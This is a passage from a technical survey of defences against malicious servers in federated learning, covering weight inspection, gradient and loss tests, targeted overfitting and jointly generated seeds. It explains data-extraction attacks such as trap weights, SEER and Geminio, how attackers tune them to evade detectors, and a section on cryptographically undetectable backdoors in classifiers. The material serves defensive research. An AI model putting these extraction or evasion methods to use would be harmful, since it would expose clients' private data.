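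Algorithm 1 runs quickly on powerful hardware. On an Nvidia A100, a data-centre processor, it took 0.16 seconds for ResNet-18 and for the deeper ResNet-34, and 2.1 seconds for a small convolutional network with larger linear layers. The time grows with the number of inputs and with the square of the number of neurons, because the diversity test compares every neuron with every other. It does not depend on how much data the client has. A phone would take longer, but it could estimate D from a random sample of pairs. The client has to repeat the tests each time it receives a model.

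### Trap weights in the first round

Carletti and colleagues did not run Algorithm 1 on trap weights, and it would probably miss them. Each neuron gets its own random arrangement of weights, so diversity and entropy are high and the matrix has full rank. The model would score a point only if its biases were all zero, as they are in many honest models.

In the first round, however, the client can compare the weights with a known reference. If training starts from random weights, the specification can name the distribution the server must draw them from, such as a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.5. The client can then test whether the weights fit that distribution. If training starts from a public pretrained model, the client can download its own copy and check that each weight matches.

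Boenisch and colleagues consider trap weights inconspicuous because their histogram looks almost Gaussian when the factor s is close to 1. They call the difference negligible at the best values for CIFAR-10 (0.95) and ImageNet (0.99), but it is obvious at 0.7, the best value for MNIST. The background of MNIST digits is all zeros, which add nothing to a neuron's total, so the server needs a stronger imbalance to keep neurons inactive.

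But a histogram of all the weights doesn't show how they are arranged within each neuron. Suppose each neuron has 3,072 inputs, the number in a CIFAR-10 image, and the weights have a standard deviation of 0.5. If the server drew the weights honestly, the sum of each neuron's weights has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of about 28 across neurons. With trap weights, each neuron's positive weights are copies of its negative ones multiplied by −s. If s = 0.95, the sum is close to −31 for every neuron and varies by less than 1, which cannot happen by chance in a layer of 1,000 neurons. A client can check for the copying even more exactly by sorting each neuron's positive and negative weights by size, because every matching pair will have the same ratio.

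Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi describe a variant without these traces. The server draws ordinary Gaussian weights and multiplies the positive ones by s, without matching the two halves. The sums then vary as they should, and a single neuron looks normal, but the layer as a whole does not. With s = 0.99, the average weight is about −0.002 instead of zero. In a layer of 1,000 neurons, which has three million weights, chance would shift the average by only about 0.0003 in either direction, so the deviation is seven times what the client should expect.

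Their strongest attacks avoid this test as well, because they can leave the weights exactly as an honest server would draw them and change only the biases. In the version that needs no data from clients, the server assumes that each neuron's total follows a Gaussian distribution. It calculates the mean μ and standard deviation σ of this total from the neuron's weights. To make the neuron respond to k examples in a batch of B on average, it sets the bias to

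b = −μ − σ Φ⁻¹(1 − k/B)

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. With honest Gaussian weights and these biases, the server recovered 98% of ImageNet batches of 300.

No test of the weight matrix can detect this attack, because nothing is wrong with the matrix. The biases, however, are conspicuously large. For the CIFAR-sized neuron, σ is 8, so to make it respond to one example in 100, the server has to set the bias about 19 below −μ, and −μ itself varies by about 14 between neurons. Typical biases are therefore tens of times larger than typical weights, although the specification may require them to be zero. Shrinking the weights and biases together would not hide this, since their ratio would stay the same.

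Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi report no tests of how detectable their constructions are, and the experiments of Carletti and colleagues predate those constructions. Judging from the formulas, the altered biases would pass Algorithm 1 because they are neither sorted nor evenly spaced, but they would fail a first-round comparison with a declared distribution.

Comparing the weights with the expected distribution cannot rule out every kind of cheating. A server could draw thousands of sets from that distribution, try each on data similar to the clients', and send the one that leaks the most information. That set would still fit the distribution. If the weights are generated from a public random seed, clients can recompute them, which leaves the server much less room to choose.

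### Later rounds, and whether a client can ever be certain

After the first round, the client no longer knows what the weights should look like. Training shifts their average, widens their spread and makes weights within a neuron depend on one another. Boenisch and colleagues trained a network on MNIST from uniformly distributed weights and found that the distribution became wider and more bell-shaped. A client that treats a wide Gaussian distribution as a sign of trap weights would therefore also suspect models that nobody has tampered with.

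Boenisch and colleagues argue that a client can never be certain that weights are manipulated. A client that sees the model only once does not know the other clients' data or how training went, so it cannot rule out an honest origin for unusual weights. A client that takes part repeatedly can compare successive models, but it must still decide whether the change between them came from genuine updates. Training involves random choices, and modern hardware does not always give the same result twice, so even someone with all the data could not reproduce the step exactly. Boenisch and colleagues also cite work by Shumailov and colleagues on choosing natural examples so that their combined gradient matches almost any target. A client cannot prove manipulation if some batch of real data could have produced the same change.

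This rules out proof, but a client needs much less to decide whether to train. The existence of a suitable batch does not make it likely that honest clients, who do not coordinate their data, would use it. If the server replaces a trained layer with newly drawn trap weights, the layer no longer resembles the one the client saw before, and a few honest updates are unlikely to cause such a change. Carletti and colleagues also found the attacks they studied easy to tell from honest training in practice, even in late rounds. Most of their false alarms came from testing the model's behaviour rather than inspecting its weights.

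The argument is more convincing for small changes. Multiplying a layer's positive weights by 0.99 changes half of the layer's weights by 1%, which could easily pass for an honest update. Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi applied this scaling to random weights and combined it with their method of subtracting recovered examples. For CIFAR-10 batches of 128, this raised the share of examples recovered from 67% to 82%. Nobody seems to have tried it on a trained layer, where it may work less well. A client selected once in a hundred rounds would also have only an old model to compare against, and would have to expect large differences.

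The uncertainty matters less for convolutional networks, where a client can check in any round for filters that copy the image, because ordinary training does not seem to produce them. In models that begin with a fully connected layer, trap weights do not need such filters, so the weights in later rounds provide much weaker evidence.

### A cryptographic limit on inspection

The tests described so far each target a known kind of manipulation. A result from cryptography shows that some kinds of harmful change to the weights cannot be detected by any test that runs in a reasonable time. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) studies a company that trains a classifier for a customer and hides a backdoor in it. With a secret key, the company can flip the classifier's answer on any input by changing the input slightly, for example to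 get a loan approved.

A backdoor is white-box undetectable if no efficient algorithm can tell the backdoored classifier from an honestly trained one, even with access to all the weights and the training data. Such backdoors have been constructed for two kinds of network, both with a single hidden layer.

The main construction uses random Fourier features. Each hidden neuron has random Gaussian weights and takes the cosine of its total input, and training adjusts only the output layer. The dishonest company draws the hidden weights from a slightly different distribution, in which they are regularly spaced along one secret direction. Adding the key to an input shifts every neuron's total by about half a period of the cosine, which flips the sign of every cosine and therefore of the answer. Telling these weights from Gaussian ones without the key is a problem called continuous learning with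 errors. It is at least as hard as finding approximately shortest vectors in lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions), and much of the cryptography meant to withstand quantum computers relies on that task being hard.

The other construction covers networks with random ReLU neurons. Its security rests on the hardness of sparse principal component analysis, the task of finding a hidden direction that involves only a few features and along which the data vary unusually. This hardness relies on the assumption that no efficient algorithm can find a group of fully connected points planted in a large random graph. Goldwasser and colleagues also showed how to use digital signatures to put a backdoor in any model, but they proved this backdoor undetectable only to people who can query the model and not read its weights. Clients in federated learning can read the weights, so the proof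 does not apply to them.

In both white-box constructions, the company runs the agreed training procedure on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers. A server that chooses the initial weights is in a similar position, so a proof of correct training is not enough if the server picks the randomness. The constructions also imply that weights can pass every practical statistical test against a declared Gaussian distribution and still contain something harmful.

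The proof does not show that a server can hide weights that extract data. The backdoor changes the model's output on altered inputs, whereas a data-extraction attack needs the gradients of unaltered inputs to reveal those inputs. The proof gives no reason to think that the backdoored networks leak more through their gradients than networks without a backdoor. The networks are also much simpler than most in use, and their hidden-layer weights stay fixed, while federated learning normally changes all the weights in every round. Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether their white-box backdoors can survive such training.

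Their definition implies that manipulated weights leaking far more than honest ones can be undetectable only if extracting the data requires a secret key. Otherwise the client, which has both the weights and the gradient, could try the extraction on its own batch, and success would distinguish the manipulated weights from honest ones. Trap weights, Scale-MIA's first step and the altered biases can all be tested this way because extraction requires no secret. SEER's hidden decoder acts as a secret key, but there is no cryptographic proof that it is secure.

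## Testing the model on the client's own data

Learned malicious weights can pass every inspection described so far, but they still have to make the client's gradients reveal more than honest weights would. The client can check for this before sending an update by running the received model on its own examples. If the model behaves strangely, the client skips the round, and the server gets no update from which to extract the client's data.

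### When one example dominates the gradient

Some attacks push a batch's average gradient towards a few examples and suppress the others, as *The Gradient Puppeteer* (2025) describes. Garov and colleagues proposed a measure for detecting them, the disaggregation signal-to-noise ratio or D-SNR. The client computes each example's gradient separately. For every linear and convolutional layer, it takes the norm (overall size) of each of these gradients and divides the largest norm by the sum of the others. The D-SNR is the highest ratio in any layer:

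D-SNR = max over layers W of [ maxᵢ ‖∂Lᵢ/∂W‖ / (Σᵢ ‖∂Lᵢ/∂W‖ − maxᵢ ‖∂Lᵢ/∂W‖) ]

Suppose the gradients of four examples in a batch have norms of 2.0, 1.5, 1.0 and 0.5 in one layer. The ratio of the largest norm to the sum of the others is 2.0/3.0, or 0.67. If a manipulated model changes the norms to 12, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, the ratio rises to 12/0.3, or 40, and the client's averaged gradient is nearly a scaled copy of one example's gradient. If the other three norms are zero, the ratio is infinite. Garov and colleagues used a threshold of 5 in their experiments, while Wang and Li treat values above 1 as malicious. The ratio for an unmanipulated model depends on the batch size, because equal norms give 1/3 in a batch of four but 1/63 in a batch of 64.

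D-SNR works well against gradient magnification, an attack that Wen and colleagues published in 2022. The server changes only the network's final layer, which computes a score for each class. It keeps the weights for one class, such as cats, sets the weights for all other classes to zero, and gives those classes a high constant bias. The model then assigns every image a very low probability of being a cat. For an image of a dog, the cat score is about right, so almost no error flows back through the cat weights, and none can flow through the zero weights. For an image of a cat, the error is large. If the batch contains one cat, the gradient in the earlier layers comes almost entirely from that image, and the server can search for an input that reproduces that gradient. When several images belong to the same class, a variant of the attack uses a feature of the images to single one out.

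The original attack has an infinite D-SNR. Garov and colleagues weakened it to see whether it could escape detection. They attacked 100 CIFAR-10 batches of 128 images at each of four strengths and checked each model with D-SNR and the test for filters that copy the image. At the greatest strength, the server recovered an image from 77% of the batches, but only 4% of the attacks succeeded undetected. At the lowest strength, these figures were 8% and 1%. Across all four strengths, at most 8% of the attacks succeeded undetected.

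A model from an honest server can also have a high D-SNR, especially if it has overfitted (memorised its training data). Most examples then produce almost no error, so a single unusual one can dominate the gradient. Garov and colleagues consider it correct to flag such a model, because the batch really is exposed. A high D-SNR is therefore a good reason to skip a round, but only weak evidence that the server cheated.

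D-SNR misses attacks that expose many examples at once. Wang and Li ran the imprint attack with 128 neurons on ResNet-18 and found D-SNR values close to zero before and after the manipulation, though they note that the measurement may have left out the inserted layer. Including that layer might not help. In the earlier example with records p and q, the gradients in the imprint layer have norms of 0.18 and 0.28. The ratio is only 1.6, yet the server recovers both records exactly by subtracting one neuron's gradients from the other's.

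Trap weights go undetected for a similar reason. Each neuron isolates a different example, so no example dominates the layer as a whole. A client could compute the ratio for each neuron separately, but this would also flag many honestly initialized models, because some neurons in a wide layer with random weights respond to only one example by chance.

*Hidden Data Privacy Breaches in Federated Learning* (2024) describes an attack that spreads the stolen data over several rounds, which keeps each example's gradient small enough to stay below the D-SNR threshold.

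### How SEER and Geminio choose their targets

Garov and colleagues designed SEER to recover an image without letting it dominate the gradient. The server separates the image from the rest of the batch only after receiving the update, using a secret decoder.

Suppose three examples have the gradients (2, 1), (4, 2) and (1, 3), and the server's secret rule is to subtract twice the second number from the first. The rule turns the first two gradients into 0 and the third into −5. The client sends only the average, (7/3, 2), which the rule turns into −5/3, exactly the third example's share. The D-SNR is 0.83, and the largest gradient belongs to an example that the rule removes, so a client that does not know the rule sees nothing unusual.

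In a real network, the gradients do not line up this conveniently, so the server trains the model until they do. It first chooses a property that usually singles out one image, such as being the brightest in the batch. It then draws batches from its own data, simulates the gradients a client would return, and passes them to a decoder with two parts. The disaggregator d is a linear rule like the one above, and the reconstructor r turns its output into an image. The server adjusts the shared model and both parts of the decoder together to minimise

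‖r(d(g*)) − x*‖² + α Σ ‖d(gᵢ)‖²

where x* is the target image, g* is its gradient, and the sum runs over the other images in the batch. The first term rewards an accurate copy of the target, and the second rewards cancelling everything else. The number α sets the balance between them. The server sends the trained model to the clients and keeps the decoder.

SEER recovered a good copy of one image from 94% of CIFAR-10 batches of 128 and from 82% of ImageNet batches of 64. In the comparison with gradient magnification, it succeeded on 90 of 100 batches, and neither test flagged any of these attacks. For small images, training took up to seven days on one data-centre processor, and decoding took less than two seconds per batch. For ImageNet, training took 14 days and decoding about 18 seconds per batch. The server does not need much data that resembles the clients'. With only 2,500 training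 images, SEER succeeded on 81% of batches, and a decoder trained on CIFAR-10 recovered scaled-down photographs of skin conditions from 98% of batches.

A second learned attack, *Geminio* (2024), lets the server describe its target in words, such as "human faces" or "any weapons". The server scores its own images by how well they match the description, using a model that links images with text. It then uses these scores to train the shared model so that matching images cause large errors and others cause small ones. The matching images then dominate the gradient, and the server reconstructs them with an ordinary search. If several images in a batch match, no single image necessarily dominates, so D-SNR may remain low.

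### Five trial steps before training

Wang and Li propose a test intended to cover all these attacks. Before normal training, the client trains the received model for five steps on 128 random examples from its own data. It monitors the parts of the network that attackers most often manipulate: the first and last linear layers, the first convolutional layer and up to three batch normalization layers, which rescale the values inside the network using their mean and spread across the batch. In a transformer, it also monitors the attention layers at the beginning and end.

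After each step, the client records the mean, standard deviation and largest absolute value of the weights and biases in these layers. For batch normalization, it records the layer's outputs instead. It then calculates a Z-score for each quantity:

Z = (x − μ) / σ

Here x is the current value, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the values recorded so far. If any score exceeds a threshold, the client skips the round. The whole procedure took 0.72 to 0.88 seconds on a desktop computer with a powerful graphics card.

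There is little evidence for this test. Wang and Li report scores for only one attack, gradient magnification, which D-SNR already detects. The manipulated linear layer scored about 2,160 for its weights and nearly 100 billion for its biases. An honest ResNet-18's scores peaked at up to about 4,000 during training, so a threshold high enough to avoid flagging honest models would miss the change in the weights. Detection would depend entirely on the biases, which some linear layers don't have.

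A Z-score above 3 is normally unusual, so scores in the thousands for an honest model suggest a problem with the measure. The client estimates σ from only a few snapshots. If a quantity has barely changed between them, σ is close to zero, and even a small change produces a very large score. The same effect probably explains much of the score for the biases.

Wang and Li monitor batch normalization specifically to detect SEER, but they report no scores for a SEER model and no false positive rate. Their honest model was trained centrally. In federated learning, a client may receive a model that other clients have trained on very different data, which could make the first few steps less steady.

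### Does SEER need batch normalization and single-step updates?

Wang and Li consider their test largely unnecessary because they think SEER cannot work in realistic systems. They argue that it depends on batch normalization, which many newer networks don't use, and on clients that return a single gradient. If they are right, a client could defend against SEER by insisting on a network without batch normalization and a protocol in which clients don't return a single gradient.

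Batch normalization makes the result for each image depend on the other images in the batch. SEER can therefore target the brightest image in a batch, whatever its actual brightness. Without this dependence, the server would have to fix a brightness cut-off in advance. If one image in 128 exceeds the cut-off, the probability that exactly one image in a batch of 128 does so is

128 × (1/128) × (127/128)¹²⁷ ≈ 0.37

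Layer normalization and group normalization, the usual replacements, process each image separately, so Wang and Li conclude that they make SEER ineffective. But their calculation implies only that SEER would succeed less often. A server that recovers an image from 37% of batches has about a 90% chance of recovering at least one image in five attacked rounds, if the rounds are independent. This estimate also assumes that SEER trains equally well without batch normalization, which their paper does not test.

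Garov and colleagues compared two versions of SEER on CIFAR-10 batches of 128 images. The attack succeeded on 94% of batches when the server targeted the brightest image in each batch, and on 54% when it used a brightness cut-off designed for secure aggregation. For dark images, the rates were 81% and 62%. Choosing the target relative to the rest of the batch helps, but both versions used a network with batch normalization, so the comparison does not show how SEER performs without it.

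The argument about single-step updates rests on another experiment by Garov and colleagues. They sent out a SEER model, let eight clients train it honestly for several rounds, and then applied the original decoder to new gradients. The success rate was 94% after two rounds and 89% after three, but fell to 26% after four and 6% after five. Wang and Li infer that FedAvg must weaken the attack even more, because clients take many local steps before returning anything.

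Local training could plausibly protect a client, but the experiment did not test this. Under FedAvg, the client computes its first gradient on the exact weights the server sent, and that gradient remains part of the update. Later gradients add noise that the decoder may or may not be able to remove. Step size also matters. With one step five times as large as those in the main experiment, the success rate was 91%. Garov and colleagues suggest that the server could also retrain its decoder as the model changes. Local training weakens some other attacks but not all of them, so a client should test it directly before relying on it.

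Removing batch normalization is still a sensible precaution in federated learning. Clients with different data calculate different batch statistics, and combining them can reduce the model's accuracy. However, a dishonest operator who writes the specification could ask for both batch normalization and single gradients without arousing suspicion.

### Comparing the new model with the last one

Wang and Li also note that a manipulated model should start with a higher loss on the client's data, because the server has not trained it only for the clients' task. Carletti and colleagues based two tests on a similar observation. The client keeps the model it last trained and runs both that model and the new one on all its data. An honest server should have changed the model only gradually.

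Garov and colleagues argued that watching the loss was unlikely to expose SEER, because losses on individual clients are noisy and the attack needs only one round. Carletti and colleagues avoid part of this noise by testing both models on the same examples. In a run they show, the client's accuracy collapsed as soon as the server sent a SEER or Geminio model.

Their Algorithm 2 compares the examples' losses, and Algorithm 3 compares the examples' gradient norms. Each checks for several warning signs and raises an alarm if it finds at least two.

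| Warning sign | Conservative | Standard | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Losses (Algorithm 2)** | | | |
| Highest loss above this value | 25 | 10 | 4 |
| and more than this many times the old highest loss | 20 | 10 | 1 |
| Share of examples more than 3 standard deviations above the old mean | 50% | 10% | 1% |
| New 95th percentile divided by the old one | 3 | 3 | 0.8 |
| New relative spread divided by the old one | 2 | 1.5 | 1.1 |
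| **Gradient norms (Algorithm 3)** | | | |
| Fall in the mean | 80% | 50% | 0.001% |
| Fall in the standard deviation | 40% | 20% | 0.001% |
| New mean below this share of the old one | 10% | 10% | 10% |

The first two rows together count as one sign. The relative spread is the standard deviation divided by the mean.

The loss test suits Geminio, which creates a few very large losses. Suppose a client has 100 photographs, and the previous model's losses on them had a mean of 0.5, a standard deviation of 0.4, a 95th percentile of 1.4 and a maximum of 2. The new model has a loss of 0.1 on 97 photographs and 30 on the three that match the server's description. The maximum has risen 15-fold, and the relative spread has risen from 0.8 to about 5.1. With the standard settings, these two signs are enough to raise an alarm. The other two signs are absent, because only 3% of the losses are unusually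 high and the 95th percentile has fallen. With the conservative settings, a 15-fold increase does not count as a sign, so the client would train on this model.

The gradient test targets SEER, whose training makes most gradients unusually small. A fall of more than 90% in the mean norm always triggers an alarm because it satisfies two of the conditions. A smaller fall triggers an alarm only if the mean and the standard deviation both drop far enough.

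The comparison may also help against handcrafted attacks that overwrite a trained layer, such as trap weights and perhaps the attack by Gong and colleagues, because overwriting the layer will probably make the model's predictions much worse. Slight changes to the weights would be harder to notice.

### Detection rates

Carletti and colleagues tested the two algorithms together with Algorithm 1, which inspects the weights. The four attacks were Scale-MIA, the paired-weight attack, SEER and Geminio. They simulated training with 10 and with 100 clients on several image datasets, and gave clients different mixtures of classes. The server behaved honestly except in a few rounds near the beginning, in the middle and at the end of training, when it sent manipulated models to some clients. They repeated each of the 22 combinations of attack, dataset and number of clients ten times.

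With the standard settings, the tests caught every attack in all 22 combinations. The false positive rate was below 1% in 19 of them, but was 7%, 24% and 34% in the other three, all of which had 10 clients. Conservative settings reduced the two highest rates to about 4%, and the true positive rate stayed close to 100%. In a smaller set of experiments where all clients had similar data, one combination had a false positive rate of 23%.

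The loss test caused most of the false alarms in the two worst cases, probably because the client compares the new model with one it has just trained on the same examples. The old model fits those examples unusually well, so averaging it with other clients' models can raise the losses even when the server is honest.

The false positive rate also seems hard to predict. For ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 by 10 clients, the rate was 34% in the Scale-MIA experiments and 7% in the SEER experiments. The batch size was also the same, so the difference must come from other details of the setup. A client therefore cannot adopt the published thresholds and expect the published error rate. It would need to calibrate them on rounds in which it has good reason to believe the server was honest.

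In many systems, a client takes part only occasionally, and an honest model may change a great deal between the rounds that client joins. Carletti and colleagues tested this case by selecting 30% of the clients in each round. They measured the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a test ranks a random manipulated model as more suspicious than a random honest one. A perfect test scores 1, and guessing scores 0.5. For SEER and Geminio, the AUC was between 0.989 and 0.999.

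These scores are encouraging, but the test was fairly easy. With 30% participation, a client returns after about three rounds on average, whereas a phone may wait hundreds of rounds. The experiments also used only Tiny-ImageNet, a collection of small photographs on which false alarms had been very rare in the main tests. A client cannot tell from an AUC how many false alarms to expect at a particular threshold.

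A new client has no earlier model for comparison. Carletti and colleagues suggest using a randomly initialized model, or the public pretrained model if training started from one. In their experiments with partial participation, some clients were attacked in their first round, but Carletti and colleagues do not report these clients' results separately. A random model is a reasonable reference in the first round of training but a poorer one for a client that joins later. An honest model that has already learned the task usually has much smaller gradients than a random one, and Algorithm 3 treats small gradients as a sign of SEER.

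The tests also take time. On an Nvidia A100, comparing the losses took 1.4 seconds for ResNet-18, 3.1 for ResNet-34 and 13.8 for a small convolutional network. Comparing the gradients took between 10 and 19 seconds. Both times grow with the amount of data the client has, and a phone would need much longer. Testing only a random sample would be faster, but it might miss an attack on rare examples. If three of 1,000 photographs match a Geminio description, a sample of 100 contains none of them about 73% of the time.

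### The burden of false alarms

The conservative false positive rate for the worst combination is 4.1% per round. At that rate, a client would average about four false alarms over 100 rounds, and its chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.959¹⁰⁰, or about 98%, if the rounds were independent. At a rate of 0.1%, the chance would be about 10%. Rounds are probably not independent, because a client with unusual data is likely to trigger the same test repeatedly, which would concentrate the alarms on fewer clients.

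Most alarms would also be false if attacks were rare. Suppose a server attacks a client in one of 1,000 rounds. With a false positive rate of 4.1%, the client can expect one correct alarm and about 41 false ones, so only about 2% of alarms would indicate a real attack.

Whether this matters depends on how the client responds. Skipping 4% of rounds loses little training, so a client can reasonably be cautious. But if the same clients keep dropping out, the model will learn less from their data, and their patients or users may be the ones for whom it already works worst. A client would need much stronger evidence, such as repeated alarms or similar alarms at several independent clients, before publicly accusing the server or leaving the project.

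Under Algorithm 1, a client that detects manipulation stops training and notifies the server. A malicious server can learn from the notification which attacks the client can detect. It can learn some of this even without a notification, because it sees that the client returned no update. The client would do better to report a detection to someone other than the server's operator.

### Servers that train against the tests

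The perfect detection rate applies only to attackers who did not know about the tests. Carletti and colleagues did not include attackers who trained their models to pass the tests.

The server has the previous honest model and data resembling the clients', so it could train a manipulated model to pass the client's tests. It could do this by adding a penalty to SEER's objective whenever the losses or gradient norms differ too much from the honest model's. Because the published tests have fixed thresholds, it could also try several manipulated models and send one that passes. Carletti and colleagues acknowledge that future attackers will have to make their models behave consistently with earlier training.

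It is less clear how well such an attack would work. SEER needs gradients that its decoder can separate, and keeping them at a normal size might make this harder. The penalty might also reduce the quality of the recovered images, as happened when Garov and colleagues weakened gradient magnification to lower its D-SNR. But SEER was designed with D-SNR in mind and kept a high success rate at normal D-SNR values, which shows that an attacker can train a model to pass a test. Comparing the model with the previous one gives the attacker more to imitate, but a client cannot assume that the attacker will fail.

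Researchers disagree about how serious a threat learned manipulation is. Wang and Li consider it minor in practice. *TIGER* (2026) studies attacks by servers that follow the protocol and treats them as more realistic, partly because clients may detect a malicious server if they can audit the model. Garov and colleagues see SEER as evidence that malicious servers are a real danger, and saw no clear way to detect SEER when they published it.

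The results of Carletti and colleagues partly support the sceptics, since a client can detect SEER and Geminio in their original form. But the client has to keep an old model, run the tests in every round and accept some false alarms. SEER has already worked against clients that do none of this, on standard networks with batch normalization and single-gradient updates. The sceptics' case is strongest for systems that use neither, although nobody in this exchange has tested SEER directly on such a system.

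### A server that overfits the model to one client

A server can also expose a client's data without designing any weights. *Poison to Detect* (El Mestari, Zuziak and Lenzini, 2026) studies a server that combines updates honestly for most clients but sends a targeted client a model based only on that client's own updates. Over several rounds, this model memorises the client's data, which the paper calls targeted overfitting.

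The weights come from ordinary training, so inspecting them would probably reveal nothing. The model also fits the client's data well, so its losses would not rise. The immediate danger is membership inference, in which an attacker works out whether a particular record was in the training data. El Mestari and colleagues measured the attack's success by its AUC, which rose from 0.51, close to guessing, to 0.70 on MNIST, and from 0.75 to 0.97 on PathMNIST, a collection of images of human tissue.

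To detect the attack, the client puts a mark in its update and checks how much of it survives in the next model. If the server averages many updates, the mark should become faint. El Mestari and colleagues tested three kinds:

- **Flipped labels:** the client gives some examples from its rarest class a wrong label and checks whether the next model repeats the mistake.
- **A trigger:** the client adds a small white patch to some images, trains the model to assign them to a chosen class, and checks whether the patch still has this effect.
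- **A fingerprint:** the client adds a small secret pattern of numbers to its update and measures how strongly the pattern appears in the next one it receives.

Unlike the other tests in this section, these can run only after the client has sent an update. They cannot protect that first update, but they can limit the damage because memorisation builds up over several rounds.

When the server targeted one of five clients, fingerprints gave the best results. They classified every case correctly on four of five datasets and 75% of cases on the fifth, MNIST. Accuracy ranged from 52% to 100% for flipped labels and from 52% to 90% for triggers, so on some datasets these two methods were hardly better than guessing. Both methods rarely missed an attack but raised many false alarms.

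Fingerprints failed on most datasets when the server targeted three of seven clients together. With equal weighting, an honest server would reduce each client's fingerprint to a seventh of its strength and the dishonest one reduces it to a third, a much smaller difference than that between a fifth and full strength in the single-target test. Flipped labels worked better, although their signal was also weaker. Any of the methods may give false alarms to a client with very unusual data, because the honest model can resemble that client's update when no other client has similar data.

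The marks slightly corrupt the training data or the update. One client using them had a negligible effect on the model's accuracy. When 10 of the 20 clients flipped 35% of the labels in their rarest class, accuracy on PathMNIST fell by about two percentage points. Some servers discard unusual updates to block malicious clients, and they could mistake a marked update for an attack.

Secure aggregation based on masks that cancel out can prevent targeted overfitting, because the server cannot decode the sum of a subset of the updates. Without such a partial sum, the server has to send the targeted client a different model from everyone else's, which clients could discover by comparing the models they received.

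## Fixing the initial weights so the server cannot choose them

Inspecting and testing a model can reveal manipulation only after the server has chosen the weights. In the first round, clients can prevent the server from choosing them. If training starts from random weights, the participants can generate them together, and if it starts from a pretrained model, they can agree on a particular file.

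Software draws random weights from a pseudorandom generator, a program that expands a short number called a seed into a long sequence of random-looking numbers. The same seed and generator always give the same sequence, so anyone who has both can rebuild the initial weights. In the federated learning systems of *FRL* (2021) and *Sparse Random Networks for Communication-Efficient Federated Learning* (2022), the server picks a seed and sends it to the clients, who rebuild the weights themselves. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), a proposal for monitoring large training runs, recommends a known generator and a short seed so that an inspector can later confirm the initial weights were random.

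### Why the server should not pick the seed

A server that has to disclose its seed cannot send trap weights, because it has no practical way to find a seed that produces them. But it can still try many seeds on its own data and keep the one whose weights leak the most, and no statistical test would reveal this.

The server would probably gain a moderate amount by trying many seeds and keeping the best. Suppose honestly chosen seeds expose 26% of a batch on average, normally distributed with a standard deviation of two percentage points. The best of 1,000 seeds would then expose about 32.5%, and the best of a million about 36%. The two-point standard deviation is an assumption, and the advantage would shrink on the clients' real data because the server chose the seed using other data.

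*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) studies how a developer can prove which data it used to train a model. Choi et al. warn that a dishonest developer can exploit the choice of initial weights even if an inspector checks that they look random. They require the developer to compute the random seed by hashing the training data together with a number it chooses. A cryptographic hash function turns any file into a short string that changes unpredictably if even one bit of the file changes, so the developer can find weights that suit it only by trial and error. The chosen number has 32 bits, which lets the developer run several experiments on the same data but also gives it about 4.3 billion seeds to try. A federated server never sees the clients' data and so cannot hash it, which means federated learning needs another source of unpredictability.

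### A joint seed

The participants can supply it themselves with a procedure called commit-and-reveal:

1. They agree on a specification that fixes the architecture, the distribution of every weight and bias, the generator and the number format.
2. Each participant picks a long random secret and publishes a commitment, which is a hash of the secret and the participant's name.
3. When all the commitments are in, each participant reveals its secret, and the others check it against the commitment.
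4. Everyone combines the secrets into one seed.
5. Everyone runs the generator and hashes the resulting weights.
6. Each client hashes the model it receives from the server and refuses to train if the two hashes differ.

Suppose two hospitals and a server each choose a four-bit secret. They combine the secrets with XOR, which gives 1 where two bits differ and 0 where they agree.

| Participant | Secret | Combined so far |
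|---|---|---|
| Hospital A | 1011 | 1011 |
| Hospital B | 0110 | 1101 |
| Server | 1100 | 0001 |

The seed is 0001, or 1. Suppose the generator multiplies the last number by 5, adds 3 and keeps the remainder after division by 16. Starting from 1, it produces 8, 11, 10 and 5. If the specification turns each number n into the weight (n − 7.5)/10, the model starts with weights of 0.05, 0.35, 0.25 and −0.25. If the server sends −0.26 as the last weight instead, the hash of the weights will be different.

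Without commitments, the server could wait for the hospitals' secrets, see that they combine to 1101, and send whatever value gives the seed it wants. To get 0111, for example, it would send 1010. The names in the commitments prevent copying. If the server could repeat hospital A's commitment and later its secret, the two would cancel out and hospital B alone would determine the seed. Real secrets need about 256 bits, because anyone can find a four-bit secret by hashing all 16 possibilities. Lee and Gee (2025), in *Commit-Reveal²*, combine the secrets s₁ to sₙ by hashing them together instead of using XOR:

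seed = H(s₁ ‖ s₂ ‖ … ‖ sₙ)

where H is the hash function and ‖ joins the secrets end to end.

These are standard cryptographic tools, but no one seems to have published an implementation or measurement of a joint seed for initial weights in federated learning. The closest systems use verifiable randomness for other decisions. *Lotto* (2024) and *Blockchain-based Secure Client Selection in Federated Learning* (2022) use it to stop a malicious server from choosing which clients take part in a round, and *martFL* (2023) uses it to pick which of a model's parameters to check.

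### The last participant to reveal

The last participant to reveal its secret can calculate the seed before anyone else, then decide whether to reveal the secret. In the example, the server knows that revealing its secret gives the seed 0001. If the hospitals would continue without it, withholding the secret gives 1101, so the server can choose between two seeds. With 20 fake clients that all reveal last, it could choose among up to 2²⁰ seeds, or about a million.

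The participants can limit this by starting again with new secrets and excluding anyone who failed to reveal. Twenty fake clients then give the server at most 21 attempts, and it has to accept or reject each seed before seeing the next. The repeated failures would also be easy to notice. However, a client with a broken connection looks the same as one that withholds its secret on purpose.

Lee and Gee make it harder for a participant to arrange to reveal its secret last. Each participant hashes its secret twice and publishes the second hash. The participants then reveal the first hashes, which together determine a random order for revealing the secrets. If 20 of 100 participants work for the server, there is still about a 20% chance that one of them goes last. Lee and Gee leave a formal security proof to future work. They measured the cost of running the protocol partly on the Ethereum blockchain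 at about $4.46 for three participants, at late-2024 prices. This cost is negligible because a training project needs only one seed.

A time lock prevents participants from influencing the seed by withholding their secrets. *Cryptocurrency Smart Contracts for Distributed Consensus of Public Randomness* (2019) describes a scheme in which participants publish their secrets in a form that takes at least an hour of computation to open, then reveal them within five minutes. Nobody can open the others' secrets in time to work out the seed early, but anyone can later recover a secret that its owner withholds. According to *RANDGENER* (2023), some schemes of this kind still let a participant who withholds a secret learn the result before the others. This matters for a lottery, but not for initial weights if the specification is already fixed.

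### Public randomness for clients who cannot take part

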